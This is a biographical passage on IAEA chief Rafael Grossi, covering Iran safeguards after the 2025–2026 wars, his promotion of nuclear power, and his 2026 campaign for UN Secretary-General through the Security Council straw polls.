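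The Cairo agreement worked in part for a while. On 19 November Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the war had not damaged, according to the IAEA (2025). The next day the Board called on Iran to account "without delay" for its enriched uranium and the damaged sites, as Iran International's *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says* (2025) reported, and Iran declared the agreement over. The Board had good reason to want an answer, but its resolution gave Tehran an excuse to shut out the inspectors Grossi had spent months getting back in.

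### The war of 2026 and the missing uranium

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Grossi told a special session of the Board on 2 March that his emergency centre was collecting information and that monitors had so far found no rise in radiation, according to the IAEA (2026). Two weeks later a projectile struck the grounds of the Bushehr power plant without damaging the reactor. In May a drone hit an electrical installation at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, which then needed its diesel generators. Grossi now had to deal with fighting near nuclear plants in a second region, as he had at Zaporizhzhia, but without permanent staff at the sites.

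In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum of understanding that provided for IAEA supervision. "Now the technical work starts," Grossi said in Geneva (UN Geneva, *Iran-US accord*, 2026). Six days later, on a visit to Fukushima, he was still insisting that the memorandum put the agency's role "in all letters" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His reading was reasonable, but the memorandum set no dates for supervision and listed no sites, which gave him little to enforce.

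Five months later, inspectors had still not seen the bombed sites. In the quarter before the Board's November meeting, they inspected only Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's repeated statements that no technical obstacle prevented a visit.

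The agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never inspected. Iran disclosed the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began. The agency told member states in November that it still "does not know" exactly where the plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

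No one has verified the 440.9 kilograms of uranium either. In May 2026, Grossi said in a conversation published by the Milken Institute (2026) that the uranium, which the IAEA used to seal and weigh, was still in tunnels at Isfahan. He was presumably relying on satellite images, which can show whether anyone has dug out a tunnel entrance but not what is in the containers behind it.

Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions allow. It argues that they currently do not, because the American president keeps threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities again. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued in November that blaming Iran for the interruption meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian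 state outlet Press TV.

Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that Iran is legally obliged to give inspectors access. A month earlier, according to The Jerusalem Post, he had pointed out that his inspectors work in Ukraine, which he considers a worse and more constant war zone. That addresses the concern about inspectors' safety, but Ukraine wants them there, while Iranian officials fear that an exact account of what survived, and where, would help the Americans and Israelis choose what to bomb next. This fear does not release Iran from its agreement, but it helps explain why offers of "technical and gradual measures" have not succeeded.

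### Did his reporting help start a war?

Iran's case against Grossi rests largely on the timing of events. He sent the Board a critical report on 31 May 2025, the Board used it in a 12 June resolution finding Iran in breach, and Israel attacked on 13 June. During the war, Grossi told CNN that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Iranian foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baqaei called this a "belated admission". He said Grossi had obscured the truth in a "biased report" and Israel had then used the resolution as a "final pretext" for war, according to Shafaq News' *Iran slams IAEA chief over biased reporting about nuclear program*.

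Some in Iran called for Grossi's arrest and execution. Ali Larijani, a senior adviser to Khamenei, wrote on X: "When the war ends, we are going to deal with Grossi." The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that EKO Cobra, an Austrian police special unit, was guarding him around the clock after Austrian intelligence received word of a specific Iranian threat. Argentina, the United States and the European Union's foreign policy chief defended him.

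When a reporter from Iran's state news agency put the charge to him in New York that October, Grossi said he "vigorously" rejected it. In footage from the UN (2025), he argues that nobody would go to war over a report, and that this one contained nothing fundamentally different from what the IAEA had been saying for years.

Grossi is mostly right. Israel's prime minister has said that he ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024, half a year before the report. The "admission" was not belated either, because Grossi had written in the report itself that the agency had no credible indications of an ongoing, undeclared, structured weapons programme. Baqaei has a stronger case about how governments used the document. Western governments had asked for it, and a formal finding of breach on the eve of the attack was useful to Israel, whether or not Grossi intended that. He could have made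 the reassuring sentence far more prominent before 13 June, although this is very unlikely to have stopped the bombing.

He repeated the point in March 2026, days into the second war, when he said that Iran had a large stock of near-weapons-grade uranium but that there was no evidence of a structured programme to build a bomb. In June, according to Armenpress' *IAEA has not claimed that Iran is developing nuclear weapons, Grossi says*, he told reporters that the agency had never said Iran was making nuclear weapons. It had not said so while inspectors had access to the sites, and it could not say so now. Before June 2025, the agency's statements that it had no evidence came from inspectors who regularly visited the declared enrichment plants. Such statements are much less reassuring now that inspectors cannot make those visits.

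Klarenberg (2025) made a stranger version of the charge in The Cradle, a website hostile to Western policy in the Middle East, claiming that a tool called MOSAIC, made by the American data company Palantir, had been steering inspections in Iran. MOSAIC is the agency's name for its own overhaul of safeguards computing, which it finished in 2018, according to *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification* by Aparo, who then headed the inspectors' department. Press reports have described Palantir software as one component of MOSAIC.

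Grossi denied in New York that the agency blindly follows the conclusions of "some mysterious AI platform". He said that AI helps to filter and order sources such as scientific publications, while inspectors draw the conclusions. The quotation comes from Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-written summary. The full 37-minute recording is the UN's *Press Conference*.

That fits what his staff have published. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the summary of a January 2025 workshop with 30 outside experts, reports that AI already saves time by picking out relevant open-source material and reviewing surveillance footage. It also rules out letting AI replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. A program that chooses what an analyst reads first can still influence what the analyst thinks, and the staff seem to know this, since the workshop advised checking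 AI outputs throughout a system's life. There is no public evidence that software produced the findings on Iran, which rested on uranium particles and unanswered questions.

### Selling reactors and inspecting them

Within days of taking office, Grossi went to the UN climate summit in Madrid, where nuclear power was not especially welcome. He has kept going to these summits to argue that countries cannot cut emissions fast enough without nuclear power. At the Dubai summit in December 2023, governments agreed on a text that, for the first time, listed it among the technologies to speed up. Grossi can claim only part of the credit, because several governments had their own reasons for wanting nuclear power included.

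Grossi has also sought financing for nuclear power. In June 2025 he signed a partnership with the World Bank, which had long refused to finance nuclear plants, and he says other development banks have since approached the agency. He is especially keen on small modular reactors, which cost less to build than large ones, and wants them to be "a possibility for all". Technology companies are also interested because their data centres need steady power. On 3 and 4 December 2025, the agency held its first symposium on AI and nuclear energy, in Vienna, covering reactors for data centres and the use of AI to speed up nuclear engineering.

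Critics of nuclear power have long argued that one organisation should not both promote an industry and police it. The US Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in two for this reason in 1974. The same conflict is visible in Grossi's job, since he may warn one week that a plant in a war zone could lose its cooling and urge governments the next week to build more plants.

The usual defence of the IAEA's dual role is that its founders deliberately gave it the jobs of promoting civilian nuclear technology and inspecting its use. The NPT's bargain, in which countries accept inspections in return for access to civilian technology, depends on both. For many poorer members, technical help is the main reason to care about the agency, and much of that help has nothing to do with reactors. Grossi's Rays of Hope programme, for example, supplies radiotherapy equipment to countries that have little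 or none. An ordinary power reactor is also a poor route to a bomb compared with an enrichment plant, so promoting reactors need not spread enrichment.

This answer is good on weapons, and nothing in his dealings with Iran suggests that enthusiasm for reactors has made him a lenient inspector. It is weaker on safety and cost, because a government choosing between reactors and solar panels might want advice from someone with no stake in the choice. Paying for inspectors is also a problem, because every new country with a reactor needs them, and member states have for years been reluctant to raise the agency's regular budget much beyond inflation.

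## The bid to become UN Secretary-General, 2025 to December 2026

While dealing with Iran and Zaporizhzhia, Grossi has also been running to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General for the term from 2027 to 2031. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026 after ten years in the post.

### How the UN chooses

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation. In practice the Council decides, because it sends the Assembly a single name and the Assembly has always accepted it. A state nominates each candidate, who then publishes a vision statement and answers questions from the Assembly's members at a public hearing.

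The Council's 15 members then hold straw polls, marking "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion" for each candidate. To win the recommendation, a candidate needs at least nine votes in favour and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. In some rounds these five permanent members use red ballots to show whether a "discourage" might later become a veto. The polls are informal, so a "discourage" doesn't yet count as a veto, and governments can change their minds.

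The hearings are fairly new. According to *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss*, an article in PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, governments chose the Secretary-General largely behind closed doors until 2016. That year, civil society groups and the General Assembly's president succeeded in making the early stages more open. Guterres was chosen from 13 candidates, though the Security Council's permanent members still settled the final choice among themselves. By tradition the job rotates among the world's regions, and this time it is Latin America's turn.

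### Milei's candidate

By June 2025, five months before nominations opened, the Buenos Aires Times was calling Grossi a top candidate. Ezequiel Jiménez Martínez, a researcher in international law, told PassBlue that Grossi had probably started planning early in 2024, soon after Javier Milei became president of Argentina, though this is a guess. The presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council invited nominations in a joint letter on 25 November 2025, and Milei nominated Grossi the next day.

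Milei was an odd sponsor for a UN candidate, because in September 2024 he had told the General Assembly that the organisation had turned into a Leviathan that wanted to dictate how people should live. The Argentine Foreign Ministry's nomination brochure, *Rafael Mariano Grossi, Candidate for Secretary-General of the United Nations*, is much milder. It presents Grossi as a chance for "effective multilateralism" and puts peace and security first, on the grounds that growth and investment depend on them.

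By March 2026 Grossi had four rivals. Michelle Bachelet had twice been president of Chile, and Macky Sall had been president of Senegal. Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice-president of Costa Rica, ran the UN's trade and development agency. Virginia Gamba, also an Argentine, had directed the UN office on children and armed conflict. Bachelet and Gamba were out of the race by mid-October, but several others had joined it.

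### A Secretary-General who turns up

In his vision statement, *Renewing the Promise* (2025), Grossi argues that governments still believe in the UN's mission but that the organisation has to become effective again. He was blunter in late April 2026, speaking in New York for the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series*. He asked where the UN was in the war between Russia and Ukraine, the talks between Iran and the United States, and the fighting between Cambodia and Thailand, and answered, "It was not there." A month later, at an event for candidates in London, he said that this "needn't be so" (The National, 2026). He argued that leaders at war would accept the UN's involvement only if they thought its Secretary-General could get them a better outcome than they were already getting.

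His remedy depends heavily on the Secretary-General personally. Grossi compared the Charter to a piece of music that two conductors can interpret very differently. "The secretary-general does not have power," he said. "He has authority." He believes that authority is enough for a Secretary-General to travel to a war and start talking without waiting for the Council to ask. He wondered who would object if a Secretary-General went to South Sudan when a war began there.

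His main evidence is his negotiations over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. He explained that officers on both sides had resisted a protection zone because it would have limited where they could move their forces, so he turned to rules of conduct. Because the two governments would not sign anything together, he told them that he would read out his five principles himself and they only had to keep quiet. He calls this kind of consent "constructive omission".

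This is more concrete than most candidates' talk of mediation, but it may be hard to apply to other conflicts. At Zaporizhzhia both armies had reason to fear the same accident, and Grossi could station experts there. In a civil war the two sides may share no such fear, and a Secretary-General may have nothing comparable to offer. Grossi admitted that success is never guaranteed. He attended the talks between Iran and the United States in February 2026, but they did not prevent the war.

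Grossi also promises to talk to everyone. When friends and foreign ministers urged him not to meet Vladimir Putin in 2022, he answered, "If I don't talk to him, who do I talk to?" At a press conference in Vienna on 12 June 2026, he said a Secretary-General was there to solve problems, not to be a secular pope or a judge (Vetogate's *مدير الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية يعتزم الترشح لمنصب الأمين العام للأمم المتحدة*, 2026). In July he said that as Secretary-General he would be very much like the Director General people already knew (RIA Novosti's *Гросси заявил, что при избрании генсеком ООН будет вести диалог со всеми*, 2026).

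Grossi doesn't think that accusing people gets them to agree to anything, which raises the worry that as Secretary-General he would keep quiet when a powerful state broke the Charter. He has still spoken up about the law, telling his New York audience that Zaporizhzhia is occupied territory, whatever Russia calls it.

He says less about how he would reorganise the UN. *Renewing the Promise* builds on reforms already under way, and Jiménez expects him to finish what Guterres has started by cutting the budget and staff, closing regional offices and merging agencies. In New York Grossi did not name anything he would close. He thinks agencies with a narrow, clearly defined job work well, such as those for civil aviation, shipping and telecommunications, and that problems start when the mandate is broad and governments disagree about what it means.

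On development, he pointed out that official aid had fallen by 35 per cent in three years and expected military spending to reduce it further. He wants UN officials to spend less time calling the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund unfair and more time working with them, since neither institution is about to be replaced.

Grossi said the UN was "barely making payroll" because members weren't paying. He was confident that payments would resume quite fast once governments, starting with Washington, had someone at the UN they trusted. This seems optimistic, because the Trump administration has cut its funding, is leaving several UN agencies, and objects to much of what the organisation does, whoever leads it.

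1 for 8 Billion, a group that campaigns for a more open selection, complained in its profile of Grossi that on peace and security he "has not proposed any specific reforms nor initiatives". It also found that he talked more about war than about peace, and did not connect the Secretary-General's role in preventing wars with the UN's peacekeeping and peacebuilding. His New York appearance supports this criticism. When a questioner asked how he would assemble peacekeeping forces when nobody wanted to pay for them, he talked almost entirely about restoring trust.

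### Campaigning from Vienna

In their November 2025 letter, the two presidents repeated language from an earlier Assembly resolution, writing that candidates with jobs in the UN system "should consider suspending their work" during the campaign to avoid conflicts of interest. In 2016, several heads of UN bodies had kept working while they ran, and a former senior UN official told PassBlue that some of them had lobbied in an unseemly way.

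Grossi stayed at the IAEA. On 1 December 2025 he wrote to PassBlue that the text only obliged him to consider the matter. He said he had done so and had to continue "in view of the nature and responsibilities" of his position, and that he had informed the Board of Governors. Grynspan announced when she entered the race in March that she would step down from her post. News agencies still used her title in November, so she may have taken leave rather than resigned. When PassBlue asked Grossi whether he would step down as Grynspan had said she would, he declined to comment on other candidates.

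Sam Daws, who worked in Secretary-General Kofi Annan's office, pointed out that the IAEA is only loosely attached to the UN, so the request might not have covered its head. He later added in a comment under the article that it probably did.

Grossi is right about the wording, since nobody ordered him to go, but his critics object mainly to the advantage his job gives him. The head of the IAEA meets presidents and foreign ministers as part of his work, while an outsider has to pay for each trip and ask for each meeting. Jiménez noted that Grossi had already had several closed-door meetings with Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state. Grossi declared that he would finance his campaign from his own resources. He did not answer PassBlue's question about how he would separate that spending from the agency's, and candidates don't have to update their declarations after they are nominated.

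Grossi's own account shows how hard it is to separate his IAEA work from his candidacy. On 13 March 2026 he and an IAEA team met the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, in Moscow. When asked in New York the following month how he would win the permanent members' support, he said he had discussed "these things" with Lavrov in Moscow a month earlier and with the Chinese foreign minister in Beijing two weeks earlier. Few of his rivals could have combined such conversations with official business, though neither was improper.

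The former UN official's more serious worry was that if something went wrong at Zaporizhzhia and the Russians told Grossi to back off, he would know that they could veto his candidacy. An acting head of the agency would be freer to stand up to them. The same applies to the United States and Iran. There is no good evidence that Grossi has softened a report for anyone's vote. In March 2026, while the United States was bombing Iran, he called for restraint, which did not help Washington. However, outsiders would have trouble noticing if he did leave something out, which is a good reason for candidates to step aside. In October he promised to act independently if appointed (RT's *Гросси пообещал действовать независимо в случае его назначения Генсеком ООН*, 2026).

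### Iran, and the case for a woman

Iran has no seat on the Council, so it cannot block him directly. But its officials accuse him of having helped prepare the ground for war, and a mediator whom one side distrusts is at a disadvantage in the Middle East. Grossi uses this hostility to argue for his candidacy, telling the audience in New York that he and Iran's negotiators had held cordial talks despite the threats against him. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site that interviewed him in Vienna, also wrote that he was offering his record of talking to everyone as his qualification.

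The answer is decent but incomplete. Iran had to deal with Grossi because its safeguards agreement is with the agency he runs, but it would not have to accept a Secretary-General as a go-between.

The other objection is to his sex rather than his record. All nine Secretaries-General have been men, and both the Assembly's resolution and the joint letter encouraged governments to nominate women. Grossi told Al Jazeera in late 2025 that merit should be the main criterion, not gender. Jean Krasno, a political scientist who chairs a campaign to elect a woman, found this demeaning. She told PassBlue that nobody brings up merit when governments nominate men, and that plenty of women have been presidents and foreign ministers. Jiménez thought choosing a man suited Milei's campaign against "wokeness".

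Grossi's better reply is his record at the IAEA. He had promised equal numbers of women and men on its staff, and the Buenos Aires Times reported in June 2025 that he had achieved parity. This shows that he takes women's careers seriously, but it does not answer Krasno's point about who gets the top job.

### What he has said about governing AI

Guterres said in 2023 that he liked the idea of an international agency for artificial intelligence modelled on the IAEA. Grossi sounds much less keen. In July 2026 he told the Russian state news agency that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He argued that developments in Russia, China and the United States are too complex for anyone to group together and pretend to manage. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria, and wanted to work with the leading companies to get certain minimum guarantees, as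 the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. He was optimistic about AI overall.

RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) says in its headline that Grossi opposed global control of AI. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Гросси сомневается в возможности глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), based on the same interview, says he doubts that such control is possible, which is closer to his words. He did not reject rules, but his comparison with Rosatom needs more explanation than he gave. Nuclear inspectors check declared material, but Grossi did not say who would write the criteria for AI or verify the companies' guarantees. In New York in April, he had mentioned AI while saying that the world needs more agencies with narrow technical jobs, but added that it was "a bigger debate than that".

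RIA also asked Grossi whether he would use AI as Secretary-General. He replied that of course he would, but that the final decision must remain with a human being (RIA Novosti's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком*, 2026). He was describing how he would run his own office, not proposing rules for others, and his answer matches the IAEA's practice with inspectors.

### Ten straw polls

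The Council does not publish the results of its straw polls. Its president has them passed to the governments that nominated the candidates, and diplomats leak them. Grynspan led the first round on 30 July, according to Massoud's *UN Security Council holds first secret straw poll* (2026). Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana's ambassador to the UN, came first among eight candidates in the second round on 21 August, according to Massoud's *Security Council holds second secret straw poll for next UN chief* (2026). Grossi's results from the later rounds are clearer.

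| Date in 2026 | Grossi | Grynspan |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Among the top three; two permanent members discouraged him | First, with 9 encourage; two permanent members discouraged her |
| 30 October | Second, with 9 encourage, 4 discourage, 2 no opinion | First, with 11 encourage, 4 discourage |
| 20 November | Second | First |
| 30 November | 7 encourage, 8 discourage, including three permanent members | First, with 11 encourage, 4 discourage, including two permanent members |

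The Council first used red ballots on 16 October, and they showed that no candidate had the support of all five permanent members (ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support*, 2026). American officials had been saying for weeks that none of the candidates was ideal. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, wanted "strong, energetic leadership" and a UN that concentrated on peace and security. Grossi was offering something very close to that, yet the United States did not openly back him.

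Sall withdrew the next day, and Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, entered on 21 October. Her entry led the Council to return to plain ballots on 30 October, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Grossi got nine encouragements that day, exactly the number he would need, but nobody could tell how many of the four members who opposed him had a veto.

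Three weeks later, he was still one of three real contenders going into the vote of 20 November, along with Grynspan and Nusseibeh, according to Goldberg's *A New Twist in the Race for UN Secretary-General* (2026). He finished second again, as Xinhua reported in *UN Security Council holds 9th straw poll for next secretary-general* (2026).

Grossi lost support on 30 November. Eight members discouraged him, twice as many as a month earlier, and more permanent members opposed him than on 16 October. Nusseibeh and Rodrigues-Birkett each got eight encouragements, and only one permanent member discouraged Nusseibeh, down from three on 20 November. The leaks aren't perfectly reliable, since reports differ on whether five or seven members discouraged Rodrigues-Birkett, but the Jerusalem Post's *UN chief frontrunner Rebeca Grynspan faces opposition, Nusseibeh gains ground* and the Associated Press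 give the same tally for Grossi.

Nobody has disclosed which three permanent members discouraged him. Russia and China, which often side with Iran at the IAEA, seem the most likely, but at least one of Britain, France and the United States must have discouraged him too. Nusseibeh's entry doesn't fully explain his decline, because she was already in the race when he got nine encouragements, and members can encourage as many candidates as they like. Some may have decided that it was time to narrow the field.

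María Fernanda Espinosa, a former foreign minister of Ecuador, withdrew on 1 December, the day after eleven members discouraged her candidacy. She said she wanted to make agreement easier. Farge and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Ecuador's Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground*, counted seven remaining candidates, including Grossi. The Associated Press reported eight on 4 December, apparently still counting Espinosa.

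As of that date, the Council had not agreed on a candidate. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, thought most diplomats were now concentrating on Grynspan and Nusseibeh, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Waltz said all 15 members wanted a decision before the end of the year but might have to make "contingency plans". The UN has not said what happens if there is no successor by 1 January. Some diplomats expect that one of Guterres's deputies would serve as caretaker while the Council kept looking, probably among new candidates.
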